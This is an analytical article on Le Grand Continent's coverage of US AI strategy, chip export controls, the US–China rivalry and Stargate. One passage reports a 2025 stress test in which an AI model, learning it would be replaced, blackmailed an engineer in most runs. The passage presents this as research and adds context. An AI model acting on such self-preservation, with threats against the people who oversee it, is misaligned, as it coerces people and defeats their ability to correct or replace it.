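# Le Grand Continent on US AI strategy, chip export controls and the US–China AI race

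## The review and how it covers American AI policy

Le Grand Continent is a Paris geopolitical review that has appeared since April 2019 and is now published in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Polish. It covers subjects as varied as law, war, religion, elections and sport, but follows American AI policy closely. It has covered the data centre boom around the Stargate venture, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, and Washington's export controls on AI chips, which ban foreign sales of the processors that train and run large AI models or require a government licence for them. Its contributors have also debated the idea of an AI race with China and how Europe should respond.

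The review grew out of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a think tank that Gilles Gressani, Mathéo Malik and Pierre Ramond founded in 2017 as students at the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris college. The think tank began with a weekly newsletter, added the review two years later and still publishes it, according to its terms of use (*CGU*). Accounts of the three men tend to leave out Ramona Bloj, as the editors complained in *Sans autre forme de procès…* (2026), a reply to a critic. Bloj, who did not study at the École normale, co-founded the review, is an editor-in-chief and runs its development.

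In the same reply, the editors say their authors include more than 1,000 academics from over forty countries, ranging from beginners to established professors. Politicians and officials also write for the review. The list of participants in the 2022 activity report of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2023) includes Emmanuel Macron, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and the political scientist Ivan Krastev. With such varied contributors, the review has no single line on American AI policy. A minister, a machine learning engineer and a doctoral student may publish conflicting views there in the same month, so each view belongs to whoever signed it. The editors say they take no subsidies or advertising, have no major patron, and rely on subscriptions.

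### From four-minute items to annotated documents

Le Grand Continent's home page sorts its output into eight formats, and four of them matter for AI policy.

The shortest pieces are the *brèves*, news items that often rest on a single chart or figure. A typical one is *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang* (2026), a four-minute read in French and Italian. It reports that Mistral Large 4, a model from the French developer Mistral, moved France into third place in the world for the power of its AI models, behind the United States and China. The longest pieces are essays and studies. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), a half-hour read in French, Spanish and Italian, looks for a path between "vassalisation" and full technological sovereignty. Full sovereignty would mean that Europe could use and develop every key technology without a foreign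 government's consent, which the standfirst treats as an illusion. Interviews are the third format.

The fourth, *archives et discours* (archives and speeches), is the most distinctive. The editors take a speech, essay or interview that people in Washington or Silicon Valley are discussing, translate it, and have a specialist annotate it passage by passage. They can do this very quickly. *L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité* (2026), an annotated French translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, appeared on 12 June, when readers had been debating the original for a day.

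### Storchan on Yampolskiy

*L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (2 May 2026) is an example of the format. In it, the engineer Victor Storchan annotates an interview that Roman Yampolskiy gave in mid-April to Triggernometry, a British YouTube show. Yampolskiy, a Latvian-born computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that nobody can control an AI more intelligent than humans and that nobody should build one. He gave the interview just after Anthropic held back its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in the main operating systems and browsers.

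The questions and answers appear in French, interspersed with Storchan's notes. Some notes only give background. When Yampolskiy mentions the Genesis project, Storchan explains that it is a 2025 federal programme meant to double American scientific productivity within a decade, and that the executive order behind it compares it to the Manhattan Project. Other notes change how a passage reads. When the interviewer cites 52% odds on the betting site Kalshi that OpenAI will reach artificial general intelligence by 2030, Storchan points out that Kalshi sponsors the show.

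The most useful note concerns blackmail. The interviewer recalls an experiment in which an AI blackmailed the engineer who was about to replace it, and takes this as clear evidence of a survival instinct. Storchan identifies the study, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, and describes the set-up. The researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company, where it found out both that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. In 96% of runs it chose blackmail. Storchan then supplies what the interviewer left out: this was a stress test and not real use, and the researchers had deliberately closed off most of the ethical ways out. (He is a little loose himself. He writes that the result generalises to 16 models, but 96% was the top rate, and some of the 16 resorted to blackmail far less often.)

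Storchan also corrects Yampolskiy's claim that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote of controlling the "light cone" of the universe. He replies that Altman wrote that AI might capture the light cone of all future value, a figure of speech about where wealth will come from. Yampolskiy also claims that the most cited computer scientists agree with him. Storchan cites two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who disagree: Yann LeCun, who calls such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Richard Sutton, who finds them overblown.

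The notes on China matter most for readers interested in American policy. Yampolskiy argues that Beijing takes safety seriously and would hold back from an arms race if Washington signalled the same. Storchan partly supports this by quoting the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. But Storchan adds that much Chinese AI regulation controls political content, and that the Chinese army's push for military AI is well documented. Yampolskiy also cites Amodei as willing to slow down if his competitors do. Storchan's note adds context missing from the video, which is that Amodei's position also involves rivalry with China, since he wants tighter controls on chip exports that would slow Beijing more than the United States.

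However, the annotation has flaws. Storchan opens with a useful distinction between AI safety (protecting people from a model's own dangerous behaviour) and AI security (protecting models and infrastructure from malicious people). But his first note places Yampolskiy in the security camp, even though Yampolskiy's central argument is that a superintelligence would be dangerous without any malicious human. The translation may have caused this mistake, since it uses *sécurité* for the English "safety" throughout. Storchan also doesn't challenge the claim that nearly 100,000 top scientists signed a letter against superintelligence. The best-known letter of that kind, the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, was open to the general public. The notes improve on the recording but are not a full fact-check, and the English original is the better source for Yampolskiy's exact words.

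Sylvain Bourmeau, who directs the French online journal AOC, has campaigned against the review since 2025. He says it gave space to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen "without distance or contextualisation", and that this lends legitimacy to the American far right. The editors reply that they keep documents for study apart from their *pièces de doctrine* (doctrine pieces), using sepia pages to mark the difference and a visual "glitch" to flag neo-reactionary authors. They add that these men already have influence in Washington whether or not a Paris review translates them. That last point is strong. The page design is a weaker defence, because sepia pages identify a text as a document but don't show whether it is true, which only the notes can do. Storchan's notes do a fair amount of this, but Yampolskiy, who wants to stop the industry, is less contentious to publish than Thiel.

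### Two series

Most of the relevant coverage appears in two running series. Storchan's piece belongs to "Puissances de l'IA" (roughly, "AI and power"), which the editors file under digital affairs. The series was running by 2023, with Storchan as scientific director. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Victor Storchan*, a conference biography, lists that role alongside a job as lead engineer at Mozilla.ai. He trained in mathematics in Lyon and at Stanford and, according to an older biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, ran machine learning work at the bank JP Morgan Chase. His technical background helps explain why the notes are strongest on how models and experiments work.

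"Capitalismes politiques en guerre" ("Political capitalisms at war") is a series on the conflict between the United States and China, filed under economics. Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani (2023) launched it on 4 January 2023 in *Capitalismes politiques en guerre*, with instalments planned for every Wednesday. Political capitalism, a term from the sociologist Max Weber, here means an economy in which the state steers business for reasons of power and security. Alessandro Aresu, an Italian philosopher and government adviser who had published a book on the idea in 2020, runs the series with Louis de Catheu, whom the launch text describes as an analyst in a French public institution. Both are close to government, and they ask what Europe should do, as policymakers would. The series was still going in April 2026, when it carried *Trump est-il en train de transformer le capitalisme européen ?* (2026),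 an interview under Shahin Vallée's byline about a new book on European capitalism, with its author.

### Paywalls and bylines

Much of the review is for subscribers only, and the public can read just the opening of some articles. A title and standfirst give the thesis without the argument. *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (2026), for example, claims in those two lines that Europe holds the key to the AI race and so far does little with it, but does not say there what the key is. It would be unfair to call such a thesis badly argued, and unwise to treat it as established.

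Each web page has an author field in its hidden data, which search engines and citation tools pick up, but the field may not name the writer. For *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), it contains "Louis Puel", while the standfirst presents the text as the French foreign minister's account of events at the UN Security Council. Puel's name is also in the field for the essays on selective sovereignty and Europe's key. The field probably often records whoever put the page online, so the printed byline is the safer guide. The difference matters because a minister defending his own diplomacy is a party to the story, unlike an editor describing it.

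### Why chips give Washington leverage

Nearly everything the review's authors write about American AI policy assumes some knowledge of how AI chips come to exist.

Training a large AI model means repeatedly multiplying enormous tables of numbers. An ordinary processor runs varied instructions quickly, a few at a time, while a graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same operation at once. Engineers designed it that way to draw video games, but the layout also suits neural networks very well. Weaker chips can do the same calculations, but a developer needs more of them, pays for more electricity, and loses time moving data between them. A country cut off from the best chips can therefore still train models, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

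Very few firms can supply the best AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them with software mainly from American companies. It owns no chip factories, so TSMC makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan. No other manufacturer matches TSMC in making the most advanced chips. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories depend on machines from a few suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands.

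Europe's main role in this chain is through ASML, which makes lithography machines that use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines, so more transistors fit on a chip. ASML's most advanced machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. No other company sells such machines, and TSMC could not make Nvidia's best chips without them.

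The United States has leverage because it sits so far upstream in the chip supply chain. It can stop Nvidia from selling finished chips to Chinese customers, and it can also restrict the software and machines that a Chinese factory would need to make its own. The second kind of control is harder to evade, because a lithography machine the size of a bus is much harder to smuggle than chips. In the launch interview, Aresu describes the United States as using this position to put China's chip industry in a "straitjacket". De Catheu adds that the American controls are unilateral, yet bind allies whose products contain American components. ASML's machines contain such components, including a light source from a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, so the Dutch government does not decide alone on the exports it licenses.

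The United States does not make the lithography machines, the best chip factories are in Taiwan, and much of the memory is Korean, so American controls on China work only as long as the allies go along, whether from conviction or under pressure. In January 2023 de Catheu already saw friction with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and judged that Washington had not yet persuaded its allies to fear China as much as it did.

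## Chip export controls from Biden's 2022 rules to the 2026 truce

Between 2022 and 2024 the Biden administration made it steadily harder for China to buy AI chips. The Trump administration has been less consistent. In 2025 it blocked sales of a weakened Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and then approved a far stronger chip. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, this time for Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres.

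### Counting a chip's power

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes protecting technology as one of the speech's four pillars, which also included research funding and scientific talent.

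Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced rules requiring companies to get a licence to sell China advanced chips, computers containing them, or certain machines for making them. BIS argued that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, planning and mass surveillance. Velliet and Seaman (2022), of the French foreign policy institute Ifri, thought Washington had the wider aim of freezing China's chip industry at its existing level to preserve the US lead.

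The 2022 limits covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling to China. A year later BIS closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test and judging chips on arithmetic speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with a main limit of 4,800. BIS also controlled some weaker chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

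Nvidia designed around this too. The rules covered chips with a TPP above 2,400 if their density was at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's new chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly escaped both limits. It also had very fast memory, which made it much better at running models than at training them.

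### A buyer in France and a buyer in Poland

Chinese companies were also buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. In the last days of Biden's term, BIS responded with a worldwide licence requirement, with exemptions. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lists eighteen favoured places besides the United States. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members are on the list, including France but not Poland.

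A French company could have bought as many chips as it liked without a licence. It would have signed a one-time certificate promising neither to pass the chips to companies from outside the favoured group nor to rent those companies enough computing power to train a top model. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller would have had to send BIS that certificate. Buyers would have had to be both located and headquartered in the favoured group, so a Polish company's subsidiary in Paris would not have qualified.

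A buyer in Poland would have faced the following limits. The last column converts them into H100s.

| Limit for Poland | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed purchases for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the Polish government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
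| One vetted data centre company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One vetted data centre company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

By 2027 a single vetted company could have held more than six times the standard allowance for the whole country, and its chips would not have counted against that allowance. BIS wanted companies to accept American security conditions, and the low national allowance gave them a reason to. BIS set the limits for vetted companies about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The rule also covered the trained parameters ("weights") of the largest closed AI models.

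No Polish buyer was ever subject to these limits. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. But the list had already shown seventeen EU governments how Washington ranked their companies.

### From the H20 to the H200

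In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security worries.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic power, which gives it nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Officials who favoured such sales argued that exports would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips.

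BIS formally changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the eligible chips include the H200, and the conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Sellers must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from American ones, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

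### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, either by owning a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, or by renting time in someone else's. The 2023 rules required exporters to get a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left some exporters unsure whether they still needed one. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had stayed in force throughout.

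The rule of 19 November 2026 on renting chips requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators can't get under the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites. If an operator takes on Chinese customers later, the licence requirement applies from then on. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS suspects that chips leak to China through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so it also added a general licence requirement for those countries, with an exception for American companies there.

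The same rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Biden's officials had rationed chips by country, whereas Trump's officials look mainly at who uses them. A Polish company without Chinese customers can now buy chips on much the same terms as a French one.

BIS (2026) announced the rule in an odd press release. It stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations. It also described the chips as "super intelligence" technology.

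### Political capitalism

By January 2023, three months after the first rules, Aresu and colleagues had explained such controls as a case of political capitalism in the interview that opened Le Grand Continent's series. As Aresu describes it, states now use trade, finance and technology as political weapons, label companies as enemies because of where they are or who owns them, and involve national security officials in decisions that companies used to make alone.

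According to the interview, Britain controlled technology and skilled labour in the nineteenth century to protect its economic lead, and the Western powers rationed exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. On this account, the unusual period was between the fall of the Soviet Union and the mid-2010s, when Western elites believed in *doux commerce*, the idea that trade makes nations gentler, and treated technology as a public good for all humanity. Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that Chinese attempts to control the internet were like nailing jelly to a wall. By Biden's time, the White House regarded science as a national asset to guard from rivals.

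If Aresu and de Catheu are right, a new president would not bring back open trade, and Trump's record supports them. He has let Nvidia sell China stronger chips than Biden allowed, but he decides which chips it can sell, who can buy them and what share of the revenue the government gets. Taking a quarter of the revenue from a private company's export sales fits political capitalism better than Biden's rules did.

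### The Japanese precedent

Six months later, de Catheu returned to the subject with Mathilde Velliet, the Ifri researcher who had written about the 2022 controls. In *Capitalismes politiques*, de Catheu and Velliet (2023) call the Cold War neither the only comparison nor necessarily the best one. The standfirst of their study, subtitled "la Guerre de Quarante Ans" (the Forty Years' War), goes further and suggests that the parallel makes little sense. The United States and China depend on each other economically, quarrel over trade, and compete above all in new technologies, which reminds de Catheu and Velliet of America's conflict with Japan from the 1980s to the mid-1990s.

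They first compare American complaints about Japan and China, which were much the same. Japan's trade and industry ministry chose strategic sectors, steered bank credit towards them and organised research consortia. China's government also picks sectors, and state-owned companies produce between 25% and 40% of the country's output. American officials accused both countries of holding down their currencies and keeping out foreign goods. They also feared losing the technological lead, and AI was already among their worries in the 1980s.

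Washington then used the same tools against China that it had used against Japan. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president punish unfair trade practices, and Congress strengthened it in 1988 with Japan in mind. The threat of using it was usually enough with Japan, and it helped to produce agreements on supercomputers and satellites in 1990. Trump went further in his first term and imposed heavy tariffs on Chinese goods. Congress also let the committee that screens foreign takeovers review and block deals in 1988, after Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, and widened the committee's powers in 2018 because of Chinese investment. Official lists of "critical technologies" also date from the late 1980s.

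Chips were at the centre of both disputes. In the 1980s Congress helped to create Sematech, a research consortium for American chipmakers, and the Pentagon covered half its costs with $500 million over five years. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided more than $40 billion. De Catheu and Velliet also write that Ronald Reagan kept tariffs on Japanese goods until the two countries reached and implemented a chip agreement in 1986. (The order was different. He imposed the tariffs in 1987, after concluding that Japan was breaking the agreement.)

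De Catheu and Velliet acknowledge that the parallel with Japan fails for export controls. In the 1980s Washington wanted Japan to buy more American chips and never used export controls to slow it down. Japan was an ally that kept military spending to about 1% of its output, while China is a strategic rival whose government encourages companies to share technology with the army. American pressure on Tokyo over export controls concerned sales to the Soviet Union. Japan reformed its controls under that pressure after it emerged in 1987 that Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviets equipment that made their submarines quieter. De Catheu and Velliet compare this with early 2023, when Washington persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

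So Japan is a good precedent for the tariffs, takeover reviews and subsidies, but the Cold War is a better one for chip controls. Japan's example is also little help in predicting how China will react, because Japan relied on American troops for its defence and could hardly retaliate.

### Aresu on Europe

De Catheu and Velliet end by describing American political capitalism as only now emerging. Aresu thinks it is much older. In a working paper for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *De-risking and tech supply chains* (2023), he rejects the economist Branko Milanovic's division between a liberal capitalist America and a political capitalist China. He sees the United States as a democratic form of political capitalism, with economic warfare laws dating back to 1917.

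Aresu considers export controls the most significant of Washington's weapons. Washington accepts losses for its own companies at key points of the supply chain to hurt an adversary more. Those companies then bargain over the rules. In July 2023 Aresu correctly predicted that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, would gain influence over the design of the controls. Huang lobbied Trump for access to the Chinese market in 2025 and got permission to sell both the H20 and the H200 there.

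Aresu also worries that the justification has no clear limit. He asks whether everything connected with AI becomes a matter of national security if AI has military uses, and complains that "national security is to our world what pink is to Barbie's world".

He thinks Europe is badly placed for this. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so more and more economic questions fall to 27 governments with different interests. Large European companies, especially carmakers, treat access to China as vital and underestimate Beijing's plan to replace them. The controls could even hurt European chipmakers, because Chinese manufacturers that can't make advanced chips may expand in older types, where European companies compete with them.

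His remedies are weaker than his diagnosis. He proposes a "Committee on Stupid Regulation" of technology entrepreneurs, more public and private capital for growing companies, and better technical skills among officials, workers and schoolchildren. Entrepreneurs are not neutral judges of regulation, and none of these measures would have moved Poland up the American list. His brief support for a stronger European export control policy is more relevant, since ASML's machines give Europe leverage of its own.

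### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that the controls slow China is how hard Chinese companies work to get round them. They have bought American chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented them abroad, which costs money and carries legal risk. They would have little reason to do this if good Chinese chips were plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

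The opposing view is that the controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. IRIS (2025), a French institute for international relations, describes China as building its own technological ecosystem in response to American sanctions, and mentions a state venture capital fund of $138 billion over 20 years for fields such as AI and quantum technology. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H20 also supports this view, since a government that only wanted computing power would have welcomed the chip.

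However, China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Aresu quotes Xi Jinping telling engineers in 2014 that China must master core technologies with its own hands. He also cites a 2021 Nikkei Asia investigation, which found that hundreds of people at the memory chip maker YMTC had spent two years tracing the origin of every part and chemical in its supply chain. That work was already meant to shield the company from American sanctions. The October 2022 controls probably sped up a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

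So far, the case that export controls slow China at the frontier is stronger than the case that they have backfired. Trump's reversals may still have combined the drawbacks of blocking sales and allowing them. By blocking the H20 in April and releasing it in July, he gave Chinese buyers a new reason to distrust American suppliers but denied them chips for only three months. Sullivan himself now calls for "a clear definition of success" and a steady strategy for reaching it (*The Tech High Ground*, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

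### The Washington summit

Unlike Japan in the 1980s, China can retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, Beijing responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for several of these metals, and some Western factories soon ran short of magnets. By June, as Il Post's *La Cina ha una cosa in più* (2025) explained, Trump knew that he could not push China too hard in trade talks. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later linked the return of the H20 to the deal on magnets.

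Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 was friendly, and Trump planned to meet him at the airport, a rare gesture for an American president. But the summit did little more than extend the trade truce and left the disputes over Taiwan, AI, technology and rare earths open, according to Diario Sabemos' *Trump recibe a Xi con todos los honores* (2026).

In *Trump et Xi Jinping ne sont pas en train de faire la paix*, Benjamin Bürbaumer (2026), an economist at Sciences Po Bordeaux, warns the review's readers not to mistake the truce for peace and compares the calm to the eye of a cyclone. He writes that the warmth mainly reflects a deepening divide, not a triumph of *doux commerce*. The United States is trying to break China's monopoly on rare earths while Beijing speeds up its technological race. On that reading, the truce would last only as long as each side needs what the other controls.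 Days before the summit, Rossi (2026), in *Trump-Xi, la tregua possibile che non fermerà la competizione*, had also predicted a truce that would not stop the rivalry.

The EU Institute for Security Studies prefers the term "G2 bargaining", in which the United States and China strike deals that everyone else has to live with. Much of 2025 fits that description. Washington allowed H20 sales to China after the magnet deal. At the end of October, Beijing suspended its broadest rare earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump approved H200 sales to China less than six weeks later.

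The rule on foreign data centres supports Bürbaumer's argument. BIS issued it seven weeks after the summit and five weeks after his article, and it took away a source of computing power that Chinese companies relied on. But bargaining explains the decision to sell the H200 better than his argument does, even if the rivalry is getting worse. A government that expects a worsening technological conflict has little reason to sell its rival a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the one it blocked that spring, unless it needs something in return or thinks that sales will keep the rival dependent.

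## Stargate, the AI Action Plan and the data centre build-out

Washington's AI strategy consists of restricting chip exports and building computing power at home. The best-known American data centre project is Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration.

### Who pays for Stargate

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood beside Trump. Their companies were setting up a joint venture to build AI data centres across the United States. According to the law and security journal Just Security, its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI took charge of operations, with Son as chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners.

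The partners said they would start investing $100 billion immediately and reach $500 billion over four years. Computing's *$500 billion ‘Stargate’ project to boost AI in the USA* described the first $100 billion as money the company had already received, but the partners had only promised it. GZERO Media (2025) reported that Elon Musk, then close to Trump and a rival of Altman's, publicly doubted that the companies had the financing.

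None of the money was federal, but the companies needed electricity and permission to build on federal land. Trump promised emergency declarations so that they could generate electricity "at their own plants if they want". Biden had already signed an order, a week before leaving office, to lease Defense and Energy Department sites for data centres and new clean power plants.

Trump also promised more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *The Stargate Project* (2026), puts the target at just over 25,000 on-site jobs.

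### From Abilene to Ohio

Ellison said at Stargate's launch that data centres in Texas were already under construction, and in July 2025 OpenAI switched on the first phase of a huge complex in Abilene, according to Fortune (2025). The OECD entry gives Stargate's planned capacity as nearly 7 gigawatts (GW), about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. OpenAI had announced the same figure in September 2025, along with five new sites.

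OpenAI's plans have since outgrown the original venture. In July 2026 it planned to spend $750 billion on infrastructure by 2030, starting with a $20 billion site in Georgia, the French technology site Developpez.com reported in *OpenAI prévoit d'investir 750 milliards de dollars dans des infrastructures d'IA*. Natural gas would power the expansion, with a quarter of the supply coming from simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat and so pollute more for each unit of electricity. OpenAI promises to pay all the infrastructure costs in Georgia but gets large local tax exemptions, so a privately funded data centre can still cost the public money.

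A month later OpenAI agreed to rent the largest AI data centre yet announced, in Ohio, for twenty years. Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $105 billion of the financing, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI va louer pour vingt ans dans l'Ohio le plus grand centre* (2026). SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, will build, own and run the site, which will contain only Nvidia's computing equipment (*OpenAI annonce la construction d'un gigantesque centre de données d'IA dans l'Ohio*, also from Developpez.com). Nvidia is therefore taking on some of the risk that OpenAI, its own customer, can't pay. If demand for AI is weaker than expected, OpenAI, SoftBank and Nvidia could all lose money.

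### The Action Plan and its three orders

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 federal actions planned for the following weeks and months, according to *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and groups the measures under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* (2025). Each order corresponds to one of the groups.

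The innovation measures mostly remove regulation and spread the use of AI, especially in government and the armed forces. They also encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Although the plan is deregulatory, it also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems and better ways of testing them. The accompanying order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to other customers.

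The White House complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It wants faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and looser environmental rules, including those on clean air and water. Trump's order on permits covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also directs the Commerce Department to support large projects, possibly with loans, grants or tax incentives. Stargate began without federal money, but later projects may be able to get it. The same order revoked Biden's order on federal sites, which provided for clean power plants, but kept the idea of building on federal land.

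Hine and Floridi (2025) argue in *Winning the AI Race?* that the AI Action Plan continues an existing American strategy of AI leadership. This is truer of data centres than of safety rules, since Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office.

The third group combines tighter enforcement of chip export controls with a campaign to sell American AI to allies. Trump's order on the American AI stack starts that campaign.

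### How an ally would buy the American stack

A "stack" is everything a country needs to use AI, sold as a package. Under the order, a group of American companies might propose one for Poland's hospitals. It would have to include chips and servers, cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications for doctors. The companies would name Poland as a target country, state who would build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they wanted.

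The Commerce Department would then work with other departments to choose among the proposals. Winning packages could get government loans, guarantees, political risk insurance or help with feasibility studies. The companies would still have to follow American export controls, and Poland would face conditions too. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney expects that partners will have to accept tighter export controls and security requirements.

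The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) went further five days after the launch. Its *U.S. Presents "AI Action Plan"* (2025) says partners must negotiate individually and accept the entire American package, and considers these requirements stricter than Biden's Diffusion Rule. This overstates the order, which makes the full package a condition for federal support but not for buying chips, so a Polish company can still order Nvidia processors and run a French model on them.

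Many European buyers might prefer the package anyway, because it comes with cheap finance and needs less expertise. In *Trump’s AI plan throws a wrench into EU’s tech sovereignty ambitions*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) sees this as a danger to European independence and singles out the possible bundling of Nvidia chips with American cloud services. Europe has no real alternative to the chips, but it has its own cloud companies. An American cloud provider can also cut off a customer after a quarrel with Washington, while chips that a European company owns keep working.

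### Customers or partners?

*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Washington treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply. It compares the likely result to Microsoft Office, which became so standard that it was hard to leave. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects might together provide 2% of global computing power in 2027.

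Chatham House does see one opening for countries such as Britain, which could build their own products on American open models. (It exaggerates the novelty of these. American companies had not kept all their models closed, since Meta had been releasing its Llama models for years.)

Ronan Murphy of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington is more hopeful. He calls the plan "America First" but "far from America Alone". He points out that it borrows European ideas, such as rapid adoption of AI in public services and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. All EU countries can now get the chips for their planned AI factories, and the United States needs Europe's lithography machines to compete with China. Murphy was not speaking for CEPA as a whole, and another CEPA article warns that abandoning AI safeguards will increase pressure on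 Europe.

Murphy welcomes the plan's instruction to American diplomats to work on AI standards through the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, but Chatham House notes that the plan attacks those same bodies for burdensome regulation and Chinese influence. The official summary supports Chatham House's reading because it lists this work under countering China. The order on exports also supports it, since allies appear there as target countries. Murphy is right that Europe has something to bargain with, but the plan does little to make Europe a partner.

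### The review's position

Searches of the review's French, Spanish and Italian editions found no 2025 article on Stargate or the Action Plan. Its publisher, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, responded to the wider build-out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the Stargate launch, with *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive*. In it, Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025) called AI critical infrastructure comparable to electricity or the internet and discussed how Europe could finance its own. The Brussels think tank CEPS had already called Stargate "Europe's wake-up call" in *Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy* (2025).

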